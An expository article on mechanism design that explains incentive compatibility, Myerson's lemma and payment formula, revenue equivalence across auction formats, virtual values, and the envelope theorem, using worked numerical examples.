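# Which allocation rules can payments make truthful? Myerson's envelope formula and Rochet's cyclical monotonicity

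## Private types, allocation rules and payments

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose outcomes when the choice depends on information that only the participants have. For example, a seller does not know what a buyer would pay, and a regulator does not know a firm's costs. The designer can ask, but participants may answer falsely to get an outcome they prefer. The usual remedy is to try to set payments for each answer so that nobody gains by answering falsely. Whether such payments exist depends on the rule that turns answers into outcomes, and two classical results describe the rules for which they do. Roger Myerson's 1981 result covers agents whose private information is a single number, and gives the payments as an integral. Jean-Charles Rochet's 1987 theorem covers private information of any kind, through a condition on cycles of possible reports.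 Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, lists the regulation of firms, non-linear pricing, auctions and optimal taxation among the uses that made the theory successful.

### One buyer and one good

A seller has one good and one potential buyer. The most the buyer would pay is a number t, called her *type*, which she knows and the seller does not. The seller does know the set of possible types, called the *type space* T. If three goods were for sale, a type could instead be a list of three values, and *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence* (Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues, 2008) allows T to be any set.

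The seller commits to two functions and then asks the buyer to report her type. The *allocation rule* f assigns an outcome f(s) to each report s, and the *payment rule* p sets the amount p(s) that a buyer who reports s must pay. Outcomes may be lotteries, so with a single good an outcome is the probability q that the buyer gets it. A risk-neutral buyer of type t values this chance at q·t. If her chance of winning is one half, she is indifferent between paying 5 for certain and paying 10 only if she wins. Myerson (1981) therefore works with expected payments in *Optimal Auction Design*, and lets a bidder pay even when someone else gets the object.

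Write v(a,t) for the value of outcome a to type t, in units of money. A buyer of type t who reports s then has utility

v(f(s),t) − p(s).

Economists call this form *quasi-linear*. Utility is the value of the outcome minus the payment, so one unit of money is worth the same to every type and at every outcome. This rules out buyers whose willingness to pay depends on how much cash they have left. Rochet points out that the 1987 theorem needs no other assumption on preferences.

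It is easy to write down payments that fail. Suppose the seller always hands over the good and charges whatever value the buyer reports. Every buyer will then report the lowest type in T, and the seller learns nothing. A pair (f,p) is *incentive compatible* if no type gains by reporting another:

v(f(t),t) − p(t) ≥ v(f(s),t) − p(s) for all s and t in T.

The left-hand side is what type t gets from honesty. This quantity is the *indirect utility* U(t), and much of the later argument concerns U, which often has a simpler shape than the payments themselves. Adding and subtracting v(f(s),s) on the right turns the same constraint into

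U(t) − U(s) ≥ v(f(s),t) − v(f(s),s).

Truthfulness requires type t's utility to exceed type s's by at least the extra value that t, compared with s, places on s's outcome. Otherwise, t would gain by reporting type s. Rochet interprets these constraints as no-envy conditions. If the types were different people, none would prefer another's outcome and payment to their own.

An allocation rule is *implementable* if some payment rule makes it incentive compatible. Many rules are not. For example, let T contain only the types 20 and 30, and let f give the good to type 20 and nothing to type 30. A buyer who reports 20 pays a, and a buyer who reports 30 pays b. Type 20 reports truthfully only if 20 − a ≥ −b, so a − b must be at most 20. Type 30 reports truthfully only if −b ≥ 30 − a, so a − b must be at least 30. No a and b satisfy both conditions, so f is not implementable. If the extra payment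 for the good is low enough for type 20 to accept, type 30 will also want the good at that price and will report 20 to get it.

Adding the same constant to every payment does not affect these comparisons, because the constant appears on both sides. Implementability therefore does not determine the overall level of payments. Participation limits that level, because a buyer who expects to lose by taking part will stay away. Hart and Nisan, whose example appears below, account for participation by including in T a type who values nothing, gets nothing and pays nothing. Any buyer can then secure a utility of zero by reporting that type, so the participation constraint becomes one more incentive constraint.

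### Why direct questions suffice

Sellers rarely ask buyers for their types. They usually run auctions, post prices or haggle. But by the *revelation principle*, any outcome that such a procedure achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by a direct mechanism, which asks bidders for their types and makes truthful reporting an equilibrium. Myerson's version starts with any auction game and an equilibrium of it, meaning a plan for each bidder that assigns a strategy to each possible type, such that no bidder gains by changing plan alone. The seller can replace the game with a direct mechanism that collects the types, works out the strategy each bidder's plan prescribes for the reported type, and carries out the result. If a bidder could gain by lying in this mechanism, the same bidder could have gained in the original game by "lying to himself" and playing the strategy meant for another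 type, which is impossible because the original plans were an equilibrium.

A first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the winning bid, illustrates the construction. Suppose two bidders have independent types, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 30. In equilibrium, each bids half of their type. In the direct version, the bidders report their types, and the one with the higher report gets the good and pays half of that report, which is what a bidder of that type would bid in the original auction. If the other bidder is honest, a bidder of type t who reports r wins with probability r/30 and gains t − r/2 from winning. The expected gain, (r/30)(t − r/2), is largest at r = t, so honesty is optimal.

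The principle matters here mostly because it implies that if no payments make truthful reporting of types an equilibrium under f, then no auction, negotiation or other game with payments produces the outcomes of f in equilibrium. It does not imply that the truthful equilibrium is the only one.

### From many agents to one

With several agents, the outcome and payments depend on everyone's reports. Agent i's type is t_i, and the other agents' types are t_−i. The problem still reduces to single-agent problems in one of two ways, depending on how strong a form of truthfulness the designer requires.

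The stricter standard is honesty in *dominant strategies*, which means that reporting t_i must be optimal for agent i whatever the others report. Heydenreich and colleagues fix an agent and the others' reports, and treat f and p as functions of that agent's report alone, which gives the one-buyer problem above. The full mechanism is incentive compatible if and only if this smaller problem is incentive compatible for every agent i and every list t_−i of the others' reports. For example, in a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the rival reports 12, the remaining bidder gets the good for 12 if she reports more than 12, and otherwise gets nothing and pays nothing. Her report affects whether she wins but not the price, so she has no reason to misstate her value. The designer can also add to an agent's payment any amount that depends only on the others'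 reports without changing that agent's incentives, since her own report cannot alter it.

*Bayesian* incentive compatibility is weaker than dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. It requires honesty to be optimal on average, when the others are honest and the agent knows only the probabilities of their types. In *Weak Monotonicity and Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility*, Müller, Perea and Wolf replace the value and payment for each of the agent's reports with their expectations over t_−i, whereas the dominant-strategy argument holds the others' reports fixed. This leaves one single-agent problem for each agent, instead of one for each agent and each list of the others' reports. Their method also covers cases in which an agent's value depends on other people's types, as with a painting whose resale price depends on how much others like it.

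Averaging works because the types are independent. An agent of type 20 and an agent of type 30 have the same beliefs about their rivals, so they expect to pay the same amount if they make the same report. The expected payment is therefore a function P(s) of the report s alone. If types were correlated, the two agents would expect different payments from the same report, and the reduction would fail in this form.

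For the sale of one object, Myerson's averaged outcome is the probability Q(s) that a bidder who reports s will win. With the two uniformly distributed bidders from before, a second-price auction has Q(s) = s/30 and an expected payment of P(s) = s²/60. A bidder of type t who reports s expects a gain of ts/30 − s²/60, which is again largest at s = t. Each bidder is in effect choosing a probability of winning from a list that gives the expected payment for each one.

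The reduction concerns only incentives. A designer who is still searching for a good allocation rule cannot choose each bidder's part of it separately, because the bidders' winning probabilities cannot sum to more than one. This difficulty does not arise when the allocation rule is given and the designer only needs to know whether payments can make it truthful.

### Mechanisms as priced menus

Truthful payments work like price tags in a shop, because types that receive the same outcome must pay the same amount. Suppose that types s and t both receive outcome a. Type t does not gain by reporting s, so v(a,t) − p(t) ≥ v(a,t) − p(s), and hence p(t) ≤ p(s). Exchanging the roles of s and t gives p(s) ≤ p(t), so the two payments are equal. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020) call this the posted-price property. The argument needs only that people prefer to pay less for the same thing. It also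 explains why charging buyers their own reported values failed, because if every report leads to the same outcome, every report must cost the same.

Each outcome that f uses therefore has a single price, which one can write π(a), with p(t) = π(f(t)). Instead of asking for a type, the seller can post the list of outcomes and prices and let the buyer pick. Indirect utility is then what the buyer gets from her best item:

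U(t) = the maximum of v(a,t) − π(a) over all outcomes a on the menu.

Conversely, any priced menu on which every type has a favourite item defines an incentive-compatible mechanism, which gives each type t its favourite f(t) at the listed price, with ties broken in any way. A buyer who misreports only gets an item she could have picked from the menu herself, so truthful reporting is optimal. For one agent, incentive-compatible mechanisms and such priced menus are therefore equivalent. With several agents, the menu offered to each may depend on the others' reports, as in the second-price auction, and in the Bayesian case its items are averaged outcomes at expected prices.

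In public finance, the same idea is called the principle of taxation. Under this principle, every incentive-compatible allocation can be implemented by at least one tax system. *When a Price is Enough*, by Renes and Zoutman, credits the principle to Peter Hammond's 1979 work and adds that this tax system is often undesirable because it severely restricts what people may choose. The menu restricts choice in the same way, since it contains only the outcomes that f assigns to some type.

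### A mechanism with three types

*Extending Mechanisms* (Hart and Nisan, 2024) gives a small example that we use throughout. The buyer is risk neutral and has type 0, 20 or 30.

| Type | Probability of getting the good | Payment | Value of the outcome | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 1 | 18 | 30 | 12 |

This is equivalent to a menu with three options, which are to get nothing and pay nothing, to pay 5 for a half chance of getting the good, or to pay 18 to get it for certain. Each of the three types can misreport in two ways, so there are six incentive constraints. The next table shows each type's utility from each report.

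| True type | Reports 0 | Reports 20 | Reports 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −18 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 12 |

For instance, a type-20 buyer who reports 30 gets a good worth 20 to her and pays 18, which leaves her 2, while reporting 20 would leave her 5. The honest report gives the largest number in every row, so the mechanism is incentive compatible. No honest buyer ends below zero, so all three types are willing to take part.

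The prices also show why it works. The first half-chance costs 5 and the second costs another 13. Type 20 values each half-chance at 10, so buys only the first, while type 30 values each at 15 and buys both. A buyer of type 25, which is not in the type space, could choose from the same menu, but the designer could also add items for that buyer without changing the three original choices.

None of the six constraints holds with equality. The tightest is the one that stops type 30 from reporting 20, which would lower that buyer's payoff by 2. Hart and Nisan note that the seller could therefore raise type 20's payment from 5 to 6, and buyers would still participate and report truthfully.

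### When payments exist, and how many

Collecting the payments on one side of the incentive constraints gives

p(t) − p(s) ≤ v(f(t),t) − v(f(s),t) for all s and t in T.

The right-hand side contains no payments, so the allocation rule and the valuations determine its value for each pair of types. The designer must find a function p whose differences respect all these upper limits at once. This takes a few lines of arithmetic with three types, but an interval of types gives infinitely many inequalities, and trying out payment rules one by one is hopeless. The first question is therefore which property of f, stated without reference to p, guarantees that the system has a solution.

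The second question is how far the allocation rule determines the payments, apart from the constant that the designer can always add. In the three-type example it does not fully determine them, as the choice between 5 and 6 shows. The two auctions, however, suggest that the rule does determine average payments. Both give the good to the bidder with the higher type. The winner pays half of their own type in the first-price auction and the rival's type in the second-price auction, but a bidder of type t pays t²/60 on average in both.

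## Myerson's lemma for one-dimensional types

The two auctions charge a bidder of type t the same amount on average because they give her the same chance of winning, and because the possible types fill an interval. Myerson proved this in general. In the same lemma, he also proved that payments can make an allocation rule for one object truthful exactly when raising a bidder's type never lowers her chance of winning. An integral of the winning probabilities then gives the payments, up to a constant.

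### The setting and the statement

Myerson considers one seller, one object and n risk-neutral bidders. Each bidder's type lies in an interval, which may differ between bidders. The seller and the other bidders regard the type as a draw from a distribution whose density is continuous and positive on the whole interval. The draws are independent across bidders.

The model also lets a bidder revise her valuation when she learns the others' types, for instance because a rival's low type suggests that a painting is a copy. The model adds this revision, which may depend only on the others' types, to her own type. Changing her type therefore changes her valuation by the same amount. The revisions change what a bidder pays but none of the inequalities for her utility, so the proof below omits them.

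As before, Q(s) is a bidder's winning probability and P(s) her expected payment when she reports s. Let her types run from a to b. If she is honest, her utility is U(t) = tQ(t) − P(t). Myerson's Lemma 2 states that all bidders are willing to take part and to report honestly if and only if three conditions hold for each of them:

1. Q(s) ≤ Q(t) whenever s < t.
2. U(t) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵗ Q(r) dr for every type t.
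3. U(a) ≥ 0.

The winning probabilities must also be possible with a single object, so they cannot be negative or sum to more than one.

Only the first condition restricts the allocation rule. The second determines the payments once U(a) is known. Since Q is never negative, the second condition also implies that U never falls as the type rises, so the third condition, participation, is needed only for the lowest type.

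Monotonicity restricts how a bidder's allocation changes with her own report, with the others' reports fixed or averaged out. *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms* (Milionis and Pires, 2026) gives an example with two bidders who each report 0 or 1. The mechanism serves each bidder exactly when the other reports 0. If both raise their reports from 0 to 1, both lose the service. But a bidder's own report never affects whether she is served, so the rule is monotone in the required sense.

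### The proof

Type t values a winning probability of Q(s) at (t − s)Q(s) more than type s does. The incentive constraint that stops type t from reporting s is therefore

U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)Q(s).

The same argument with the two types exchanged gives U(s) ≥ U(t) + (s − t)Q(t). Put together, the two constraints trap the difference in utility:

(t − s)Q(s) ≤ U(t) − U(s) ≤ (t − s)Q(t).

If s < t, dividing the outer terms by t − s gives Q(s) ≤ Q(t), which is the first condition. The earlier rule that gave the good to type 20 and nothing to type 30 violates this condition, because U(30) − U(20) would have to be at least 10 and at most 0.

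To derive the integral, we divide the interval from a to t into n equal steps of length δ and apply these bounds to each step. Adding the bounds cancels the utilities at the intermediate types, so U(t) − U(a) lies between δ times the sum of Q at the left ends of the steps and δ times the sum of Q at the right ends. These two totals share every term except those for Q(a) and Q(t), so they differ by δ(Q(t) − Q(a)), which is at most δ. As the steps shrink, both totals approach the area under Q from a to t. Since U(t) − U(a) lies between them for every n, it equals that area.

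Suppose a bidder has Q(s) = s/30 on the interval from 0 to 30. With steps of length 10, the bounds imply that the utility of type 30 exceeds that of type 0 by between 10 and 20. Steps of length 1 narrow this range to between 14.5 and 15.5, and the integral of Q is 15.

For the converse, suppose Q never decreases and U satisfies the integral formula. If s < t, then U(t) − U(s) is the integral of Q from s to t. Q is at least Q(s) on that interval, so the integral is at least (t − s)Q(s). If s > t, then U(t) − U(s) is minus the integral of Q from t to s. Q is at most Q(s) on that interval, so the difference is at least −(s − t)Q(s), which equals (t − s)Q(s). In both cases U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)Q(s), so type t does not gain by reporting s. Participation follows from the third condition.

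The integral formula alone does not guarantee truthfulness. Take types between 0 and 1 and the decreasing rule Q(s) = 1 − s, with payments chosen so that U(t) = t − t²/2, as the formula requires. A bidder of type t who reports s then gets t − ts + s²/2. The derivative with respect to s is zero at s = t, but that point is a minimum, so honesty is the worst report she can make. Type 1/2, for example, gets 3/8 from honesty and 1/2 from reporting 0. kcb (2008), in *Preliminary notes on auction design*, separates the two requirements into local and global incentive constraints. The local constraint is that the slope of U must equal Q wherever U has a slope, and the global constraint is that this slope must never fall.

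### The payment as an area

Substituting the integral into P(t) = tQ(t) − U(t) gives the payment formula:

P(t) = tQ(t) − ∫ₐᵗ Q(r) dr − U(a).

The payment formula is easiest to read from a graph of Q with types on the horizontal axis, which is how Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) builds it up. The value tQ(t) is the area of a rectangle of width t and height Q(t). If the lowest type is 0 and gets zero utility, the bidder's utility is the area under the curve from 0 to t, and the payment is the rest of the rectangle, above the curve.

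We can cut that remaining area into thin horizontal strips. The strip at height q stretches from the vertical axis to the type at which the winning probability reaches q. A bidder therefore pays for each increment of her winning probability at the value of the lowest type that receives it. Milionis and Pires write this payment as the Riemann–Stieltjes integral ∫ r dQ(r), which weights each type r by the rise in Q at that type and so also covers jumps.

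For example, suppose types run from 0 to 30. Types below 20 get nothing, types from 20 up to 30 get the good with probability 1/2, and type 30 gets it for certain. The probability rises by 1/2 at type 20, which adds 20 × 1/2 = 10 to the payment, and by another 1/2 at type 30, which adds 30 × 1/2 = 15. Type 20 therefore pays 10, and type 30 pays 10 + 15 = 25.

For honesty in dominant strategies, the same formula applies with Q replaced by the bidder's chance of winning given the others' reports, and this chance must be monotone for every list of those reports. The densities do not appear in this version, so, as Myerson points out, bidders will still take part and report honestly if the seller has misjudged the probabilities. Misjudging a revision effect is more harmful, because the revisions enter the payments.

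### Paying the lowest winning value

Many allocation rules involve no lottery. Once the others have reported, the bidder either wins or loses. Monotonicity then means that there is a threshold z such that she wins if her report is above z and loses if it is below. The area under Q up to a winning type t is t − z, so the formula gives

P(t) = t − (t − z) = z,

when a losing bidder pays nothing. The winner pays the lowest value with which she could still have won.

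In the second-price auction, this critical value is the rival's report or, if the seller also sets a minimum price, the larger of that price and the rival's report. The same rule applies to blockchains, where users bid to have their transactions confirmed. *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (2026) notes that in a truthful deterministic mechanism of this kind, a confirmed user pays the lowest bid that would have secured confirmation, and everyone else pays zero.

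### Three auctions with the same average payment

Q and U(a) determine the expected payment, so we can calculate it without first solving for the bidding strategies, and then derive the bids from it. Levin does this in *Notes on the Revenue Equivalence Theorem* for two bidders whose types are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

Consider any auction with an equilibrium in which the higher type wins and type 0 pays nothing. A bidder of type t wins when the rival's type is below t, so Q(t) = t. The lemma gives U(t) = t²/2, and hence

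P(t) = t² − t²/2 = t²/2.

When two bidders have independent types uniform on [0, 1], the higher type wins, and type 0 pays nothing, Myerson's formula gives a bidder of type t an expected payment of t²/2. In a second-price auction, she wins with probability t and then pays the rival's type, which averages t/2 when she wins. In a first-price auction, she pays her bid b only if she wins, so her expected payment is tb, and b must be t/2. In an all-pay auction, she pays her bid whether or not she wins, so the bid must be t²/2.

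This reasoning gives the only possible bids for such an equilibrium, but we must still check that no bidder wants to deviate from them. We did this earlier for the first-price auction, with types between 0 and 30. In the all-pay auction, suppose the rival bids half the square of her type. A bid of b up to 1/2 then wins with probability √(2b) and gives a bidder of type t an expected payoff of t√(2b) − b, which is largest at b = t²/2.

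The payments in a particular auction can still differ substantially. The table gives an example with types 0.8 and 0.6.

| Auction | Bid of type t | Type 0.8 pays | Type 0.6 pays | Revenue here | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | t | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 1/3 |
| First-price | t/2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 1/3 |
| All-pay | t²/2 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1/3 |

The average of t²/2 over all types is 1/6, so the seller collects 1/3 on average from two bidders. Levin gets the same figure by subtracting the bidders' utility from the winner's value. The object goes to the bidder with the higher type, who values it at 2/3 on average. Each bidder's average utility is 1/6, which leaves 1/3 for the seller.

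Levin also gives an intuition for why U must rise at the rate Q. If a bidder has already posted her bid and then finds that the object is worth ε more to her, her expected payment does not change, because it depends only on the bid. She gains ε whenever she wins, so her expected utility rises by εQ(t). Adjusting her bid to the new value could increase her utility further, but in the second-price auction only by an amount of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small. The same reasoning extends to other differentiable valuations if Q is replaced by the rate at which the assigned outcome's value changes with type.

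### From payments to virtual values

A seller who wants the most revenue seems to have two things to choose, the allocation rule and the payments. The payment formula removes the second choice. Let G(t) be the probability that a bidder's type is at most t, and let g be its density. Averaging P(t) over the types gives the expected revenue from this bidder, in which the awkward term is the average of ∫ₐᵗ Q(r) dr. Each Q(r) enters that integral for every type above r, and such types have a total probability of 1 − G(r). Changing the order of integration therefore turns the average into ∫ Q(r)(1 − G(r)) dr, and the revenue from the bidder becomes

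∫ Q(t) φ(t) g(t) dt − U(a), where φ(t) = t − (1 − G(t))/g(t).

The *virtual value* φ(t) is type t's value less a correction for the higher types. If the seller gives type t a better chance of winning, the seller must also leave more utility to every type above t, because each of them could report t. The correction divides by g, so it requires Myerson's assumption that the density is positive.

Revenue is highest when U(a) = 0 and the object goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, if that value exceeds what the object is worth to the seller. For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, G(t) = t and g(t) = 1, so φ(t) = 2t − 1, which is negative below 1/2. A seller who has no use for the object should therefore keep it if nobody's type reaches 1/2, and otherwise sell it to the bidder with the highest type. With the critical-value payment, this is a second-price auction with a minimum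 price, or *reserve*, of 1/2.

With one bidder, a price of r sells with probability 1 − r, so expected revenue is r(1 − r). A University of Edinburgh lecture (2026) maximises this to get a best price of 1/2 and revenue of 1/4. With two bidders, the lecture material *Revenue-Maximizing Auctions* gives revenue of 5/12 with a reserve of 1/2, compared with 1/3 without it. With probability 1/4 both types are below 1/2, and the seller loses a sale that would have brought 1/6 on average, for an expected loss of 1/24. With probability 1/2 exactly one type is above 1/2, and the winner pays 1/2 instead of an average of 1/4, for an expected gain of 1/8. The net gain is 1/12. As kcb emphasises, the best reserve stays at 1/2 however many such bidders there are.

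When bidders' distributions differ, the object does not always go to the person who values it most. Suppose one bidder's type is uniform between 0 and 60 and the other's is uniform between 0 and 100. Under the Myerson formula, their virtual values are 2t − 60 and 2t − 100. If their types are 50 and 65, their virtual values are 40 and 30, so the first bidder wins. She would have won with any type above 45, so she pays 45, although her rival would have paid up to 65. This bias gives bidders with a high upper limit more to lose by understating their types.

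All this requires φ to rise with the type. If φ falls somewhere, picking the bidder with the highest virtual value can give a higher type a smaller chance of winning, and no payments can make that rule truthful. Myerson replaces φ with a flattened function that never decreases, which in effect treats some neighbouring types alike.

### A gap in the textbook proofs

By the lemma, two payment rules that make the same allocation rule truthful can differ only by a constant. This is correct, but Apt and Heering (2022), in *Characterization of Incentive Compatible Single-Parameter Mechanisms Revisited*, found that several standard computer science sources had not properly proved it. Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos claimed it in 2001 for every monotone rule but derived it only for smooth ones. Tim Roughgarden's 2016 textbook states it without proof.

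Noam Nisan's 2007 textbook chapter comes closer. It starts from the incentive constraints in terms of payments, which for s < t are

s(Q(t) − Q(s)) ≤ P(t) − P(s) ≤ t(Q(t) − Q(s)).

Dividing by t − s and letting s approach t suggests that P′(t) = tQ′(t). The chapter then integrates tQ′(t) by parts to get the payment formula. It justifies this for all monotone rules by the fact that a monotone function is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of total length zero.

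The argument fails for a posted price of 1/2. Q jumps from 0 to 1 at type 1/2 and is flat everywhere else, so Q′ is zero wherever it exists and the integral of tQ′(t) is zero, but the winner should pay 1/2. The argument can fail even when Q is continuous. Apt and Heering cite the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The integral is again zero, but type 1 should pay 1/2.

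The faulty step is still in use. The notes from Brown University integrate a derivative that exists only almost everywhere. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2025) gives the payment as the integral of tQ′(t) plus a constant. By that formula, winners and losers would pay the same under a posted price. In *Equilibrium*, Hartline (2013) explicitly limits the calculus argument to differentiable rules and adds a proof that needs no derivative, based on a picture of the payment bounds.

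Apt and Heering's repair compares two payment rules directly. Let D be the difference between two rules that both make Q truthful. For any two types s < t, each rule's payment difference lies between the same two bounds, so

|D(t) − D(s)| ≤ (t − s)(Q(t) − Q(s)).

It follows that D is continuous, even where Q jumps, and that its derivative is zero wherever Q is continuous. If Q has only finitely many jumps in any bounded interval, D is constant between them, and continuity forces the constants to agree. This covers posted prices and every other step rule. But a monotone function can jump at every rational number, which leaves no interval between jumps. For that case the proof uses a theorem of Goldowski and Tonelli: a continuous function is non-decreasing if it has a derivative at all but countably many points and that derivative is non-negative almost everywhere. Applying the theorem to D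 and −D shows that D is constant.

The inequality for D also gives a shorter way to finish the proof. If we cut the interval from a to t into steps of length δ and add up the inequality over the steps, the differences in Q telescope, so |D(t) − D(a)| is at most δ(Q(t) − Q(a)). Since δ can be arbitrarily small, D(t) = D(a). This argument covers all monotone rules at once, and Myerson applied the same squeeze argument to U.

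Myerson's proof does not have the gap, because it integrates Q rather than differentiating it, and every monotone function on a bounded interval has a Riemann integral. The auction textbooks by Vijay Krishna and Tilman Börgers also argue through U and reach the right result. Apt and Heering observe that both textbooks rely on Lebesgue's more advanced theory of integration without saying so prominently.

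### Where the proof needs an interval

The bounds on U(t) − U(s) hold for any two types, so monotonicity is necessary on any set of numbers. It is also sufficient for truthful payments to exist. If the type space has gaps, we can fill them with intermediate types, extend Q to those types without letting it decrease, and use the payment formula. The payments remain truthful on the original type space because removing the added types only removes incentive constraints.

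The proof requires types to form an interval only so that the steps between neighbouring types can shrink to zero. If no type lies between s and t, the step between them cannot shrink, and the bounds allow P(t) − P(s) to be anywhere in a range of width (t − s)(Q(t) − Q(s)). *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025) assumes that computers store values with finite precision, so it states Myerson's lemma with the two payment bounds instead of the formula. Some other type spaces also determine payments up to a constant, but a set of isolated numbers generally does not.

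In Hart and Nisan's example, types 0, 20 and 30 win with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. Truthfulness allows the first half-chance to cost anything from 0 to 10 and the second anything from 10 to 15, so their prices of 5 and 13 are one choice among many. Milionis and Pires note that for discrete bids, the integral formula gives the largest payments that keep the mechanism truthful when type 0 pays nothing. Here those payments are 10 for type 20 and 25 for type 30, the same as in the earlier example on the full interval. The formula also gives Hart and Nisan's prices if the gaps between types are filled differently, with the half-chance starting at type 10 and the certain sale at type 26.

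## The envelope theorem behind the payment formula

Myerson's formula relies on a bidder of type t valuing a winning probability q at t·q. Many valuations have another form. For example, a worker's cost of earning a given income falls as skill rises, but at a varying rate. For a general valuation v(x,t) of outcome x, write v_t(x,t) for the rate at which the value changes with the type while x stays fixed. In Myerson's case this rate is q, so the natural generalisation of the integral, for types in an interval that starts at a, is

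U(t) = U(a) + ∫ₐᵗ v_t(f(r),r) dr.

This is the *envelope formula*. The payment is again the value of the outcome minus utility:

p(t) = v(f(t),t) − ∫ₐᵗ v_t(f(r),r) dr − U(a).

### Mirrlees's tax problem

James Mirrlees used this idea before Myerson applied it to auctions. In 1971 he studied how a government should tax income when it observes what people earn but not how skilled they are. Each worker chooses the income that suits her best given the tax, so the government's maximisation problem contains a worker's maximisation problem for every skill level. Mirrlees treated the tax as a rule that assigns an income and a tax bill to each skill level. Incentive compatibility then means that each worker's utility, as a function of the skill she pretends to have, peaks at her true skill. The slope is zero at a peak, and this first-order condition gives a differential equation for how utility grows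 with skill. Mirrlees replaced the workers' problems with that equation, a method economists call the *first-order approach*.

In a quasi-linear version, suppose a worker of skill t needs x/t hours to earn x, and the effort costs her half the square of her hours. Then v(x,t) = x − x²/(2t²) and v_t(x,t) = x²/t³. Let skills range from 1 to 2, and suppose the government wants skill t to earn t²/2, which is half of what she would earn without a tax. At that income v_t is t/4, so the envelope formula gives U(t) = U(1) + (t² − 1)/8. Her income minus the cost of effort is 3t²/8, and subtracting U(t) leaves a tax of t²/4 + 1/8 − U(1). If U(1) is 1/8, the tax is t²/4, which is half of her income, and a worker who faces a 50% tax does choose to earn t²/2.

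### The slope of indirect utility

The textbook derivation of the formula generalizes Levin's argument for auctions. When a buyer's type rises slightly, adjusting her report has no first-order effect on U because the report was already optimal, so U changes at the rate v_t.

This argument differentiates with respect to the report, so it requires a smooth allocation rule. In *The Converse Envelope Theorem*, Sinander (2022) explains that the textbook version assumes that outcomes form a convex set of vectors, that their value has a bounded derivative with respect to the outcome, and that the assigned outcome changes at most in proportion to the change in type. Sinander points out that the last assumption excludes even Myerson's revenue-maximising auction, where a small change in a bidder's type can turn a loss into a win. Work on mechanism design after Mirrlees usually made similar smoothness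 assumptions.

Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the derivative formula needs none of this. The proof fixes one outcome and varies the type. Any type r could report t, so

U(r) ≥ v(f(t),r) − p(t) for every r,

with equality at r = t. The difference U(r) − v(f(t),r) is therefore smallest at r = t. If t is not an endpoint and both functions have a derivative there, the slope of the difference must be zero, which gives

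U′(t) = v_t(f(t),t).

On a graph with types on the horizontal axis, each item on the priced menu is a curve showing the payoff every type would get from it. U is the upper envelope of these curves, which gives the theorem its name. At type t, U touches the curve of the item that t chooses, and the two have the same slope there.

Outcomes need no order or notion of distance, because the proof never moves from one outcome to a neighbouring one. They could be medical treatments or job contracts. Only the type must vary smoothly. U can still have kinks. With a posted price of 1/2, for example, its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at type 1/2. The derivative formula does not apply there, but a single type does not affect the integral.

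### From slopes to an integral

We can recover U from its slopes, up to a constant, if U has a derivative at almost every type and its change between any two types equals the integral of that derivative. The Cantor function, which rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, meets the first condition but not the second. *Absolute continuity* guarantees both. A function is absolutely continuous if its total change over any finite collection of separate intervals becomes as small as we like once their combined length is small enough. The Cantor function is not absolutely continuous, because its whole rise occurs over finite collections of intervals with arbitrarily small combined length.

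Milgrom and Segal's integral theorem derives absolute continuity of U from two assumptions about the valuation:

1. For each outcome x, the value v(x,t) is differentiable and absolutely continuous in t.
2. There is a function b(t) with a finite integral such that |v_t(x,t)| ≤ b(t) for every outcome x and almost every type t.

Under these assumptions, every incentive-compatible mechanism satisfies the envelope formula. The proof compares two types s < t. Each could take the other's outcome at the other's price, so their utilities differ by at most the largest difference in how they value any single outcome:

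|U(t) − U(s)| ≤ supₓ |v(x,t) − v(x,s)| ≤ ∫ₛᵗ b(r) dr.

The integral of b over a set of intervals goes to zero as their combined length does, so U is absolutely continuous. U therefore equals the integral of its derivative, which the derivative formula gives.

The simplest choice of b is a constant. Review notes on MIT OpenCourseWare prove the formula in this case, where U can change by at most b per unit of type. Allowing any integrable b covers more valuations. If v(x,t) = x√t with x and t between 0 and 1, the slope x/(2√t) grows without limit as t approaches 0, but it is at most b(t) = 1/(2√t), which has an integral of 1. The bound need only cover outcomes that f assigns to some type, since only those are on the menu. In the tax example, incomes lie between 1/2 and 2, so v_t never exceeds 4.

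The envelope formula can fail when each outcome's slope is bounded but no single integrable bound covers them all. Carbajal and Ely (2012), in *Mechanism Design Without Revenue Equivalence*, recall a standard example with outcomes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Outcome n is worth 1 to all types up to 1 − 1/n, and its value then falls in a straight line to 0 at type 1. If every outcome is free, each type below 1 can get a utility of 1 by picking a large enough n, while type 1 gets 0 from everything. Suppose f gives each type below 1 an outcome whose value is still flat at that type. Then v_t is zero along the rule and its integral is zero, but U drops by 1 at type 1. A common bound b(t) would have to grow roughly like 1/(1 − t), which has an infinite integral.

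### Payments that satisfy the formula but reward lying

The envelope formula is necessary for truthfulness but not sufficient. For example, with the earlier rule q(t) = 1 − t and U(0) = 0, the formula gives p(t) = −t²/2, so the seller pays higher types more to accept a smaller chance of the good. A buyer of type t who reports s instead gains (t − s)²/2, so the truthful report is the worst one even though it satisfies the first-order condition.

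Sinander gives a starker example without payments. An agent of type t receives t·x, where x is between 0 and 1. The rules that satisfy the envelope formula are exactly those that assign the same x to every type above 0. They include x = 1, which is the best choice for all these types, and x = 0, which is the worst.

The first-order approach to taxation can fail in the same way. A tax that is optimal subject only to Mirrlees's differential equation may assign lower incomes to more skilled workers, who would then prefer to imitate the less skilled. In that case, the government's problem must also include monotonicity as a constraint.

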